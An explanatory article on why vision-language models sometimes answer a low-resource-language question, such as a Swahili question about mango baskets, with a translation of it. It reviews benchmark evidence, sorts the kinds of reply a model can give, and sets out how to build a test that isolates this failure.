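# Vision-language models that translate low-resource-language questions instead of answering them

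## How vision-language models handle questions in different languages

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and produces text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and forms, and answer questions about pictures. Many accept questions in dozens of languages, but their answers tend to be worse in languages with little training data, and sometimes they don't answer at all.

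In a constructed example, a user uploads a photograph of a market stall with three baskets of mangoes and asks in Swahili, "Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" The user wants a short answer in Swahili, such as "Kuna vikapu vitatu" (there are three baskets). The model instead returns an accurate English translation of the question, "How many baskets are there in the picture?", without answering it.

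A translation-only reply translates the question instead of answering it, although nobody asked for a translation. Researchers have documented this behaviour in text-only language models. In vision-language models, they have measured related problems, mainly lower accuracy and replies in the wrong language, but there seems to be no published figure for how often these models translate a question instead of answering it.

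### From image to reply

Most open vision-language models use a design called late fusion. A vision encoder already trained on images divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, or vector. A connector converts these vectors into the form in which the language backbone, an existing text model, receives words. The backbone takes in the converted image with the user's question and writes the reply one word or word fragment at a time.

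In Cohere Labs' *Tiny Aya Vision*, a community project that adds image input to a small text model covering more than 70 languages, the connector is much smaller than the encoder and backbone it links. The encoder has about 400 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and turns an image of 384 by 384 pixels into 729 vectors. The connector, with only about 12 million parameters, merges neighbouring patches and passes 196 vectors to a backbone of 3.35 billion parameters. Connectors can be even simpler. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Arana, Etxaniz and colleagues (2025) built an open model for Basque whose connector is a single linear layer, which amounts to one matrix multiplication.

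In this design the encoder never receives the question. The photograph of the baskets yields the same 196 vectors whether the user writes in English or in Swahili, so a difference between the two replies has to arise in the backbone. (The leading commercial models may work differently, since their developers publish little about architecture.)

Training usually runs in two stages. The first aligns images with text. Developers show the model captioned images and adjust only the connector, keeping the encoder and backbone frozen, until the backbone can use the image vectors. Cohere Labs used about 558,000 image-caption pairs for this stage. Skipping it would make the second stage less stable, because the backbone would start with image vectors unlike anything in its earlier training.

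The second stage, visual instruction tuning, trains the model on images paired with requests and good replies so that it learns to do what the user asks. This stage also changes the backbone. Arana and colleagues trained the connector and the whole backbone. Cohere Labs froze the backbone's original weights and trained about 280 million added parameters, using a method called LoRA that uses fewer computing resources. Both projects kept the vision encoder unchanged throughout.

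The second stage matters most for translation-only replies, because that is where a model learns to answer questions about pictures. If every example is in English, the model has to transfer this behavior to Swahili without any Swahili examples. Arana and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of it can transfer to Basque, but Basque has much more text available than most of the world's languages.

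In *Why Vision Fails as a Universal Bridge*, Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined what happens to non-English questions inside the backbone of LLaVA-1.5, an older open model often used in this kind of research. At each layer, they identified the vocabulary words that the model's internal states most resembled. Non-English text had already moved close to English by layers 1 to 5, whereas the image vectors did not match the names of the objects they depicted until after layer 20. Replacing the image with random noise barely altered the early shift towards English. Du and colleagues conclude that the model interprets the words before the image can help.

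These measurements used descriptions of images, not questions. The shift towards English occurs in the model's internal processing and does not by itself explain why a model would output an English translation of a question without answering it.

### Why languages end up unequal

The term "low-resource language" has no settled meaning. Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, searched the titles and abstracts of 80,314 computational linguistics papers and found that researchers had applied it or a similar term to 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) traces the definitions to four concerns: social and political circumstances, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic descriptions, and how much say a community has over technology for its language. For vision-language models,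 it is more useful to define a low-resource language narrowly, as one with little training text and usually far less image-text data.

Languages are low-resource to different degrees. Massoud and Ahmadi score 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 on the datasets, models, tests and reference works available for them, and nearly three-quarters score below 10. Basque scores well for its small population because of steady institutional effort. Malay has roughly 250 million speakers by their count but scores only 24, largely because dataset builders label most of the relevant material as Indonesian.

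Basque is fairly well off for a low-resource language. Arana and colleagues report that it ranks around 50th in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on, with about a thousandth as much text as English. That is still enough to train a decent text model. But they had no Basque image-text data to start from, so they machine-translated 2.8 million English captions for the alignment stage and 146,000 image-based questions and answers for instruction tuning.

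That route requires a good translation system, and most languages lack the material to build one. Massoud and Ahmadi found only 690 languages in the nine collections of parallel sentences they checked. Research on the problem is also limited. Alam, Chowdhury and Prince (2026), in *Multilingual and Multimodal LLMs in the Wild*, cite a survey that found 106 studies of low-resource multimodal learning, covering 75 languages in total.

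A model may do poorly in a language because plain text is scarce or because images with text are scarce. In *MultiInpaintCOCO*, Manea, Libovický and Rösch (2026) had 12 models match captions in 14 languages to pairs of nearly identical images. The amount of web text in a language was the best predictor of accuracy, with an average rank correlation of 0.56, and the widely used six-class scale of language resources was the worst, at 0.34. Azerbaijani, which had 29 gigabytes of text in the web collection they consulted, compared with 6,400 for Russian, had the lowest average accuracy. However, 14 languages is a small sample for a correlation, and one model scored nearly as well in Azerbaijani as in English (0.657 against 0.678). That model only matches images to text and writes no replies, but its scores show that scarce data doesn't always lead to poor understanding.

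Tiny Aya Vision's backbone was multilingual from the start, but its image training so far has been entirely in English. On CVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about culturally specific images, it scored about 50 per cent or more in Spanish and Portuguese. In Sinhala it scored about 21 per cent, which is no better than guessing among four options, and its scores in Kinyarwanda and Oromo were close to that. An unfamiliar script cannot fully explain the low scores, because Kinyarwanda and Oromo use the Latin alphabet. However, the model is unfinished, and CVQA's questions vary by culture, so some of the differences between languages may come from the questions themselves.

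### What a correct reply requires

To handle the question about the baskets, a model has to interpret the Swahili correctly, identify it as a question to answer, and reply in Swahili. Any one of these steps can fail while the others succeed. A model that replies "Three baskets" in English has interpreted the question correctly but answered in the wrong language. A reply that only translates the question is a stranger failure. If the translation is accurate, it is good evidence that the model interpreted the question correctly, but the model still did not treat it as something to answer.

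Vision-language models often fail to understand low-resource languages. *Afri-MCQA* (Tonja, Anand and colleagues, 2026) tested several multimodal models on judging, from text alone, whether one sentence follows from another. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a small open model, scored 81 per cent in English and 34 per cent in African languages, about what it would get by guessing among the three possible answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger commercial model, scored 90 per cent in English and 76 per cent in African languages. These low scores do not imply that the models translate questions instead of answering them, since a model that cannot understand a sentence is also unlikely to translate it well.

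Failing to answer in the language of the question is a separate problem. *CaLMQA* (Arora, Karpinska and colleagues, 2024) tested text-only models on 23 languages. Llama-3-70B wrote 79 per cent of its answers in the wrong language, mostly in English or Spanish, while GPT-4 Turbo did so about 5 per cent of the time. Those models are now old, but using the right language remains distinct from accuracy in newer vision-language models. *Cross-Lingual Gaps in Visual STEM Reasoning* (2026) audited eight of these in six Indian languages and found that models with similar accuracy differed in how often they confused scripts or mixed in English words.

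Recognising that a question calls for an answer is the hardest of these abilities to observe, because most tests remove the need for it. A multiple-choice prompt lists the options and tells the model to pick one. In the Indian-language audit, adding a translated instruction to "think step by step" lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 14.4 points in Bengali and 11.4 in Kannada. In the same languages, the share of replies from which the scoring program could extract no answer was 13 to 17 points higher than it otherwise would have been. Some of the apparent loss in accuracy may therefore come from missing answers. Those replies could be translations of the question, but they could also be badly formatted answers, and the result comes from one model and one prompt.

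### How large the gap is

In *M4-RAG* (December 2025), Anugraha, Irawan and colleagues tested 11 open vision-language models on multiple-choice questions in 42 languages, first with English instructions around each question and then with instructions in the question's language. With the non-English instructions, accuracy mostly fell by 1 to 2 percentage points in high-resource languages. It fell further in low-resource languages, often by more than 5 to 10 points in Amharic, Telugu and Oromo.

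The loss in accuracy varied widely between models. Qwen3-VL-30B lost nothing on CVQA when averaged over all languages, while Pangea-7B, a model trained specifically for multilingual use, dropped from 47 to 37 per cent on a set of food questions. Smaller models generally lost less, apparently because they slipped into English even when the instructions were in another language. Larger models tried to reply in the target language and lost accuracy as a result. A model with a small loss in this test may therefore be failing to write in the user's language.

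Anugraha and colleagues changed only the instructions, so their figures do not measure the full drop in performance when a question is asked in a low-resource language. *Afri-MCQA* comes closer, because native speakers of 15 African languages wrote each question about an image in both their own language and English. On multiple choice, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 2.4 points lower in the African languages than in English. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 18.5 points lower, at 31 per cent, which is not far above chance.

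In *MInfoVisQA*, Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models, including the current leading ones. They took 128 questions about charts and tables and produced each in 24 languages, changing the question, the expected answer and the text in the image together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a few of the models.

| Model | English | Swahili | Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
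| GPT-6 Astra (commercial) | 86.7 | 85.2 | 77.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (commercial) | 82.8 | 78.9 | 77.3 |
| Kimi K3 (open) | 83.6 | 84.4 | 64.1 |
| ZwZ-8B (small, open) | 61.7 | 37.5 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3.5-2B (small, open) | 46.9 | 25.0 | 21.1 |

GPT-6 Astra's results in English and Swahili differ by two questions out of 128, which is negligible. ZwZ-8B scores 24 points lower in Swahili than in English and 39 points lower in Telugu. Kimi K3 does slightly better in Swahili than in English but drops by almost 20 points in Telugu, so an average across languages can mislead.

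Some of these losses come from reading the charts. When Jiang and colleagues kept the question in English and changed only the language of the image, all 25 models did worse than on English images. Translation errors may also have contributed, since the two reviewers were native Chinese speakers who checked the other languages with tools. Still, the same divide appears in text-only tasks. *DeepSEA* (2026) reports that frontier models maintain their performance on Southeast Asian languages across resource levels, while open-weight models degrade severely.

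The gap is now small in the strongest models, at least in languages that Google Translate covers (Jiang and colleagues used it for their first drafts), but it remains wide in small open models. Those small models are the natural place to look for translation-only replies, but accuracy scores cannot confirm that they occur there. When Tonja and colleagues let models write freely instead of choosing from answer options, some of the smaller ones scored close to zero in African languages. Their main measure was another model's judgement of whether each reply matched the expected answer, so a confident mistake, an apology and an English translation of the question all counted as equally wrong.

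## Recognising a translation given in place of an answer

Someone has to read and sort a model's replies to find out what it wrote instead of the right answer. The table sorts seven constructed replies to the Swahili question about the mango baskets, "Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" (How many baskets are there in the picture?). The picture shows three baskets.

| Kind of reply | Example | How to recognise it |
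|---|---|---|
| Answer in the right language | "Kuna vikapu vitatu." | Gives a number, in Swahili |
| Wrong-language answer | "There are three baskets." | Gives a number, in a language the user did not use or request |
| Translation-only reply | "How many baskets are there in the picture?" | Puts the question into another language and gives no number |
| Translation followed by an answer | "How many baskets are there in the picture? There are three." | Translates the question, then gives a number |
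| Echo | "Picha ina vikapu vingapi?" | Asks the same thing again in Swahili |
| Request to rephrase, or refusal | "Sorry, I don't understand. Could you ask in English?" | Declines, or asks for a different question |
| Unintelligible text | "Vikapu picha ya ya kuna vya picha picha" | Has no recoverable meaning |

Each response belongs to the first kind in the table that fits it. The first kind is an answer, which does not have to be correct. "Kuna vikapu vitano" (there are five baskets) counts as an answer in the right language even if the number is wrong, because the model tried to answer the Swahili question.

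The first two kinds cover only replies that do not translate the question. Without that rule, a translation followed by an English answer would count as a wrong-language answer, and the translation would be missed. Noticing the translation matters because a translation-only reply may be the same kind of reply, cut off by a test's tight length limit before the model reached the answer.

A translation into any language counts, including a Spanish version of the Swahili question. An inaccurate translation counts too. "How many bags are there in the picture?" contains a mistake, which is worth noting, but it is still a translation-only reply.

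Echoes are the easiest failure to miss. The echo in the table is correct Swahili, so a reader who doesn't know the language could mistake it for an answer, and software that checks only the language of a reply would accept it. The same software would reject a translation-only reply, an English apology and a wrong-language answer, even though the last of these gives the number of baskets.

### Borderline cases

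Models often add a remark to a translation. The reply is still translation-only unless the remark, read alone, could be right or wrong as an answer to the question. "How many baskets are there in the picture? This question is in Swahili" is therefore translation-only, and so is a translation followed by an offer to help. "How many baskets are there in the picture? It shows a market stall with mangoes" is harder to classify because the model has used the image, but it is also translation-only, since the remark doesn't address how many baskets there are. If the remark were "There are several", the reply would be a translation followed by a vague answer.

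Some replies translate the question and then decline to answer it, for instance by adding "I cannot see an image." These count as translation-only replies because the table lists that category before refusals. They also need a note, since the image may never have reached the model.

A model can also translate its own answer, as in "Kuna vikapu vitatu (There are three baskets)." This counts as an answer in the right language, not a translation-only reply, because it answers the question instead of translating it. *IndicIFEval* (Jayakumar, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on simple, checkable instructions in 14 Indic languages, using text alone. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, Google's Gemma models frequently added translations or transliterations in parentheses, which lowered their scores on the automatic language check.

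A reply in the language of the question is still in the wrong language if the prompt asks for a different one. Jayakumar and colleagues also gave models prompts in Indic languages that told them to respond in English, and some models replied in the language of the prompt. On these instructions, accuracy was 28 points lower with Hindi prompts than with English ones, compared with 11 to 16 points lower for other kinds of instruction. Part of that gap is unrelated to language choice, because some replies were in English and failed only the prompt's requirement for capital letters.

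Sometimes the question asks for a translation. Suppose the stall has a sign reading "Maembe matamu" and the user asks, "Bango hili linasema nini kwa Kiingereza?" (What does this sign say in English?). "Sweet mangoes" is then a proper answer in the requested language. "What does this sign say in English?" is a translation-only reply, because the model has translated the question instead of the sign. If the user asks for a translation of the question itself, a translation is the correct answer, so the example cannot reveal the failure and should be left out of the count.

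A translation may also not be phrased as a question. Lahmi and Roger (2025), in *Multilingual VLM Training*, used a language model to translate image questions and requests from English into French and back. A request for a brief description of an image came back as "Brief description of the provided image." Similarly, a model might translate the Swahili question as "The number of baskets in the picture", which is still a translation-only reply.

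Translations of yes-or-no questions are harder to recognise. In written Swahili, "Kuna mbwa kwenye picha?" (Is there a dog in the picture?) differs from the statement "There is a dog in the picture" only by its question mark. If a model misses the question mark and translates the rest, the result looks exactly like an English answer, and a reader cannot tell from the text alone which it is.

### Evidence from text-only tests

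In a 2023 safety study of GPT-4, Yong, Menghini and Bach noted that some replies only translated the input.

*CaLMQA*, the 2024 test in which Llama-3-70B wrote most of its answers in the wrong language, is well suited to this problem and gives more detailed counts. Arora and colleagues collected 1,471 questions about local culture in 23 languages. For 11 of the languages, they took most of the questions from web forums. For the other 12, including Afar, Balochi, Fijian, Kirundi and Wolof, they hired native speakers to write them. They also had 51 general questions translated from English into the other 22 languages.

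Each of the seven models received only the question, with no instruction to answer it and no list of options, so the model had to identify the input as a question without being told. People tend to use chatbots the same way.

Arora and colleagues then searched the replies for telltale words. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained them.

| What the reply contained | Llama-3-70B | Mixtral-8x22B | Other five models |
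|---|---|---|---|
| The English name of the question's language | 37.9 | 7.2 | under 2 |
| "Translate", "translation" or similar | 19.7 | 8.4 | under 1 |
| "Sorry", "apologize" or "understand" (low-resource languages) | 14.7 | 31.5 | under 1 |
| The same words (high-resource languages) | 10.5 | 0 | under 1 |

The second row combines replies that decline to answer, replies that ask the user for an English translation, and replies that supply a translation. It also leaves out the plainest translation-only replies, such as "How many baskets are there in the picture?", because they contain neither "translate" nor "translation". The true rate of translation-only replies for Llama-3-70B could therefore be lower or higher than 19.7 per cent.

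Mixtral used apologetic words in nearly a third of its replies in low-resource languages and never in high-resource ones. Llama-3-70B used them almost as often in high-resource languages as in low-resource ones. It also often remarked on the language, as in "I see you're speaking in Balochi!" Such a remark shows that the model has identified or guessed the language, but not whether an answer follows.

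Some replies in *CaLMQA* were too repetitive to be useful. Arora and colleagues flagged any reply in which the same sequence of at least 20 tokens (words or word fragments) appeared four times or more. They flagged 52 per cent of replies from Aya-13B, a model built for multilingual use, and 13 per cent of Mixtral's. Gemini 1.5 Pro often returned an error message for low-resource languages. Anyone sorting replies should count these messages separately, because they are not replies.

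In *TLUE*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested a range of language models on nearly 23,000 multiple-choice questions in Tibetan, given as text without images. In one of their examples, GPT-3.5 Turbo repeated its input, while GPT-4o handled the same input correctly. They list repetition as one of the two main kinds of error, alongside knowledge errors, but do not count how often it happened.

The models' scores suggest that they often failed to answer, whether by translating the question or in some other way. On the general knowledge questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 3.4 per cent right, where guessing would give 25 per cent. A model that picked an option every time would not score that far below chance, so it must have failed to pick one on most questions. Even for GPT-4o, the scoring software could extract a single choice from only 57 per cent of replies.

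Gao and colleagues found that models that had scored below chance improved markedly when the prompt included worked examples, and they suggest that these models had misunderstood the task. This would fit a model that reads a question without treating it as something to answer, but the examples also showed the models what format to use, which alone could have raised the scores.

Amharic prompts seem to produce a messier mix of outputs. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that language models given Amharic prompts repeatedly restated them, produced strings that were not words and corrupted the script.

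### Evidence from vision-language models

None of these rates can be used to estimate the rate for questions about images, because adding an image to a prompt can itself lower the share of replies in the expected language, an effect known as image-induced fidelity loss.

Five studies of vision-language models cover closely related problems, but none reports a clear translation-only reply or how often such replies occur. This is weak evidence that the failure is rare, because none of the studies sorted replies in a way that would have revealed it. Developers' reports on their own models and error analyses in other languages may contain cases.

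The closest available figure to a rate comes from radiology. In *Does Language Shift Break Medical Vision-Language Models?*, Yudhistira, Malik and Yudistira (2026) translated 2,248 questions and answers about 315 medical images into Indonesian, then tested seven open models in both languages on the same images. Of the 7,990 errors that their software sorted, it labelled 89 (1.1 per cent) as replies in the wrong language, such as an English answer to an Indonesian question. Another 1,224 errors swapped yes and no, and 18 confused left and right. The remaining 6,659 went into a general class for mistakes of terminology or vision.

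The software had no class for replies that only translate the question. It might have put them in the wrong-language class or the general class, so their share could be higher than the 1.1 per cent.

The error count may also understate wrong-language answers. For one of their accuracy measures, Yudhistira and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary that treats pairs such as "lung" and "paru" as the same answer. Average accuracy on the Indonesian questions was 20 per cent without the dictionary and 37 per cent with it. Some of that difference probably comes from Indonesian synonyms, and some from short answers in English. If the error count relied on the same dictionary, it would have left out correct answers in English.

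The total of 7,990 errors is also puzzling. Yudhistira and colleagues describe the errors as questions that a model got right in English and wrong in Indonesian, but their accuracy figures imply only about 7,200 correct English answers across all seven models, so the total must include something else. The figure of 89 shows that wrong-language replies occurred in Indonesian, a language with far more text than most, but it is too uncertain to support much more than that.

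Lahmi and Roger saw something closer to repetition than translation when they adapted an English-trained vision-language model to French. They tested several versions on TextVQA, a set of open-ended questions about text in photographs. All the versions did poorly, "often repeating questions or producing incorrect sentences." Lahmi and Roger do not report how often this happened or which language the repeated questions were in. French is not a low-resource language, but their French image-text data was scarce and noisy because they had machine-translated it from English. They suspect that the models had seen too little French to learn the vocabulary, or that the translated test questions were faulty.

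On yes-or-no questions, by contrast, the versions with extra French training always answered "yes", a valid but useless answer. Testing the models only with yes-or-no questions would therefore have missed the repeated questions.

*Amharic LLaMA and LLaVA* (Andersland, 2024) gives an older example of unintelligible text. Andersland trained a small open model to answer questions about images in Amharic and compared a few of its replies with those of the 2023 version of GPT-4. One question asked what was unusual about a picture of a man ironing clothes on the back of a taxi. The small model mistook the ironing for washing but otherwise gave a sensible answer. GPT-4 gave a long reply in Amharic that, in rough English translation, described a person carrying a car and "a link dripping onto the central frame of the pan." Andersland blames GPT-4's poor Amharic, which was already improving at the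 time. None of the failures described in the paper is a translation of the question, but they are a few chosen examples and can't show how often such translations occur.

Models may not know some languages well enough to translate a question instead of answering it. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025) tested four models on five short tasks. Two used a photograph of a cat: describing the image and saying what the animal eats. The other three used only text: saying what a cat eats, translating a sentence from English, and translating it back. As a control, the researchers included Yucatec Maya, spoken in Mexico, and Udmurt, spoken in Russia, which they were certain the models did not know. All four models failed every task in both languages.

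Since those tasks included translation, models probably give accurate translation-only replies more often in languages they handle fairly well than in those they can barely handle. But the study's results are only passes and fails, so they do not show what the models wrote when they failed.

The African-language test by Tonja and colleagues probably came closest to detecting the failure. Bilingual native speakers read a sample of open-ended replies from the best model in each family, covering 50 questions per language. They would have recognised an English translation of the question, but they were asked to judge whether each reply matched the expected answer or was a valid alternative, so they would have marked a translation as just another wrong answer.

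### Answering when asked to translate

The opposite mistake also happens. Asked to translate "Kuna vikapu vingapi kwenye picha?" into English, a model might reply "Three."

Lahmi and Roger used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a text-only model, to translate their data into French, and it occasionally answered the questions instead of translating them. Long, explicit prompts worked best to prevent this. Their prompt included the line "Do not answer questions I ask, only translate them", followed by a series of worked examples. When they checked 200 questions by hand after translating them into French and back, 4 per cent fell into the lowest quality class. That class includes ordinary errors as well as attempts to answer, so the model answered at most 4 per cent of the questions in that sample.

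A model built specifically for translation can also carry out a prompt instead of translating it. Jayakumar and colleagues used one, Sarvam-Translate, to translate English prompts into Indic languages. When a prompt contained a word such as "summarize", the model sometimes wrote the summary in the target language. Line breaks in the prompt made this more common. To prevent this, the researchers removed the line break or the word before translation and put it back afterwards.

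In both cases the model acted on text it should have translated. A translation-only reply looks like the reverse error, although nobody has shown that the two share a cause. A more immediate reason to watch for answers given in place of translations is that researchers often use language models to translate test questions into low-resource languages. If the translating model answers a question instead, the model under test never receives that question.

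## Building a test that isolates the failure

In the basic test, a tester shows a vision-language model an image, asks a question about it in a low-resource language such as Swahili, and reads the reply. If the reply is "How many baskets are there in the picture?", the model has translated the question instead of answering it, but the reply doesn't show why. The model may have understood the Swahili, guessed its meaning from the image, or never received the image. To distinguish these possibilities, the tester repeats the question under control conditions that each change one thing.

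Nobody seems to have published a test that isolates this failure in vision-language models. Researchers have developed most of the parts for one while studying related problems, some of which involve only text.

### Choosing the languages

A useful set of test languages includes English, another high-resource language such as Spanish, two or three low-resource languages, and one language the model does not know. Spanish helps to show whether the failure affects every language except English or mainly those with little training data. The best low-resource languages are ones the model can partly handle, because it is more likely to translate those questions accurately without answering them. The tester also needs native speakers, and their availability may decide which languages are used.

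Developers' lists of supported languages are a poor guide to how well a model handles a language. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (January 2025) tested four vision-language models in seven languages, besides two controls. Each language had five tasks covering image description, question answering and translation. To pass a task, a model had to write fluently in the expected language and show that it understood the task. Ovis 1.6, which officially supports only English, passed at least four of the five tasks in each of the other six languages. InternVL2 failed all five in Hindi.

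Testing each task separately also showed that the models' abilities were uneven. In Spanish, InternVL2 described the picture and answered both questions but failed both translations. In Chinese, Llama-Vision passed the three text-only tasks, including translation in both directions, but failed the two that involved the image. A model that translates well but cannot answer questions about pictures might plausibly reply with a translation instead of an answer. However, each task had only one example, and the researchers call the check cursory.

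The two controls, Udmurt and Yucatec Maya, gave the researchers examples of what each model writes when it has not learned a language. A later model may have learned either one, so the tester has to confirm the choice for each model. The tester can use published scores to find candidates. *MVL-SIB* (2025) scores vision-language models in each language on matching images and text by topic. In one set of its results, scores for Kabyle, a Berber language of Algeria, stayed between about 25 and 35 per cent, while those for Japanese reached 80.

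### Choosing the questions

The questions should be open-ended. A multiple-choice test cannot show whether a model would translate a question instead of answering it, partly because the prompt already tells the model to pick an option.

Scoring also hides the failure. In *Kaleidoscope* (2025), Salazar, Fernández Burda and colleagues gave vision-language models exam questions in 18 languages and counted any reply without a valid option letter as a format error. Pangea-7B made 452 such errors on 1,000 Telugu questions. Some of those replies may have been translations of the question, but the count doesn't distinguish translations from refusals or badly formatted answers. A model that translates the whole prompt, including the options, could earn a point if the scoring program mistakes the correct option's letter for the model's answer.

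Open-ended questions are harder than multiple-choice ones, so the ones used here need to be simple. On the African-language questions that Tonja and colleagues collected, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 per cent in English with answer options and 38 per cent without them. Many of those questions depend on cultural knowledge. Counting objects, naming colours and reading signs are more suitable tasks, because if the model cannot answer a question in English, the tester learns little from its failure to answer it in Swahili.

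The answer should also depend on the image, because otherwise a correct answer in English does not show that the image reached the model. In *MIRAGE*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked leading models about images without including the images in the prompt. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60 per cent of the time. On six standard image and video tests, four leading models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy without the images or videos.

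How much the image matters varies greatly between question sets. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), at least one of five models answered 46 per cent of the questions correctly without the image. Adding the image raised accuracy by 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the subject. On Salazar and colleagues' exam questions, the gain for a small model was near the lower end of that range. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 36.9 per cent right with the image and 33.4 per cent without it, while guessing would give 25 per cent.

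To screen the questions, the tester can ask each one in English without its image and drop those the model gets right. The wording has to stay the same, because when Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three tests they tried. Screening with a prompt like that would leave in some questions the model can answer without the image.

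Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models could answer without the image, which left only about a quarter of each test. An open-ended test would probably lose a smaller share of its questions, because lucky guesses are rarer when there are no options to choose from. If three models each guess at random among four options, at least one of them will be right 58 per cent of the time.

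Lucky guesses are still possible, and "three" is a fairly safe guess for the number of baskets on a market stall. A second photograph with seven baskets would help, since a model that answers "three" both times is probably not counting. New photographs are better than public ones, which may already be in a model's training data. Tonja and colleagues encouraged their question writers to contribute their own photographs.

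### Translating and checking the questions

The tester now needs a parallel test set, with the same images and questions in every language. Native speakers can write each question in both their own language and English, as they did for Tonja and colleagues. This produces natural questions, but it is hard to cover many languages with the same set. Translating from English is cheaper and keeps the questions the same, but translation errors can create score gaps between languages that the model didn't cause.

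In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) found many such errors in MGSM, a widely used text-only test of 250 school mathematics problems professionally translated into ten languages. One English problem asks how many girls are not in the girl scouts, while the German version asks how many are. A model that solves the German problem correctly therefore gets no credit.

In the original test, GPT-5 scored 17.6 percentage points lower in French than in English. About 10 points of that gap came from software that misread French number formats. Once Peter and colleagues had also corrected the questions, the gap was 1.2 points, or three problems out of 250. But GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, still scored 18.4 points lower in Swahili than in English after the corrections, compared with 22 before.

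A bad translation could also cause the failure being tested. If the Swahili version loses its question form and reads "the number of baskets in the picture", the model has no clear question to answer and could reasonably translate the phrase instead.

Software can find some of these errors. Peter and colleagues looked for translated problems that most strong models got wrong, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro translate them again. This works only in languages where strong models already do well, which rules out many low-resource ones. It also misses errors that models can correct for. One German problem had "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models inferred the intended meaning, and the researchers found the mistake only by reading the problem.

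Another method is to translate each question back into English and compare it with the original. Won and Hu (2026) used this method in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, a text-only study of the advice that language models give about personal relationships. They generated 32 translations of every question, translated each one back four times, and chose the most consistent of the five that stayed closest to the original. In their Korean example, the chosen version wrongly puts spaces between nouns and their particles, while the runner-up is spelled normally. The method measures whether the meaning survives, but not whether the question reads like something a person would write. It also depends on good translation in both directions, and all 12 of their target languages have plenty of training data.

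Native speakers have to check every question. Tonja and colleagues had each writer submit 50 questions first, gave feedback, and kept only the writers whose work met their standard. A second experienced speaker then reviewed every question. For a test of translation-only replies, the reviewer should confirm that the sentence matches the English, sounds natural and is unmistakably a question. It would also help if someone who has not seen the English version answered each question from the picture. If that person hesitates or gives an unexpected answer, the question should be checked again.

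### Fixing the prompt

In the main condition, the model should receive only the image and the question, because an added instruction to answer could prevent the failure. Each question also needs a new conversation. If an earlier message asked for a translation, the model may keep translating.

Adding an instruction means choosing a language for it. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution*, studied this choice with MTM-Bench, which independently varies the language of the instruction, the source text and the required reply. They used all 27 combinations of English, Spanish and Chinese and gave each of 20 language models 2,430 short text-only tasks. A reply succeeded only if it had the right meaning, language and format. The table shows average success rates, in per cent.

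| What varied | English | Spanish | Chinese | Highest minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language of the instruction | 74.4 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 1.8 |
| Language of the source text | 72.9 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 2.9 |
| Language of the reply | 81.9 | 71.1 | 70.6 | 11.3 |

The language of the reply mattered far more than the other two. Models succeeded 82.9 per cent of the time when all three languages were the same, but 69.4 per cent when only the reply had to be in a different language. The rate was no lower when all three languages differed (70.5 per cent).

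Some of the Spanish shortfall comes from strict scoring, which failed replies for keeping English words such as "Room". On a subset of the tasks, a more lenient rule raised success in Spanish from 55.0 to 63.7 per cent and hardly changed the Chinese figure. Zhan and colleagues also had no native Spanish speaker to check the material. All three languages are high-resource, so the small effect of the instruction language may not hold for Swahili.

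Even so, the results are a good reason not to change the reply language by accident. A tester who tells the model to reply in English has probably made the task easier, and can no longer observe whether the model would have chosen Swahili. Instructions can also complicate comparisons between models. In *Kaleidoscope*, Salazar and colleagues gave the small open models English instructions and a simple answer format, but gave the commercial models translated instructions and asked them to reason first. Differences in format errors between the two groups could come from the prompts as much as from the models.

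### Running the controls

One control is to ask the same question in English. If the model answers "Three baskets", it received the photograph, could count the baskets and did not refuse the request. A failure on the Swahili version then has to do with the language. If the model also fails in English, the tester should drop the question or check that the model is receiving the image.

**The question without the image.** The tester sends the Swahili question alone, without mentioning that the image is missing. If the model still translates the question, the image is not necessary for the failure. If it translates only when the photograph is there, the image probably contributes. A good reply would point out that there is no picture, but given what Asadi and colleagues found, the model may well invent a number. An invented number is still informative here because it shows that the model treated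 the sentence as a question.

**A request to translate.** The tester adds "Tafsiri swali hili kwa Kiingereza" (translate this question into English). An accurate translation shows that the model can read the question. The tester can base the wording on Won and Hu's study, which used short parallel instructions in 13 languages, including "Respond", "Respond in English" and "Translate to English". The last also told the model to output only the translation. Won and Hu wanted to compare ways of eliciting advice, but a tester can use the same instructions to change the task without changing the question.

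This control often fails in low-resource languages. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) graded how well text survived translation through sequences of languages. For African and South American languages, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4 and the next-best model 43.7, compared with a top score of 91.0 for high-resource languages. Errors build up with each translation, so models should do better on a single short question, but a tester cannot assume that a model will translate it correctly.

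The tester adds an explicit request to answer, "Jibu swali hili" (answer this question). If the model now answers, it already had the ability, and the bare question was not enough to prompt it. If it still translates, it may have failed to recognize the instruction too, especially if it translates the instruction along with the question. Repeating the request in English can settle whether it did, although this may also make the model reply in English.

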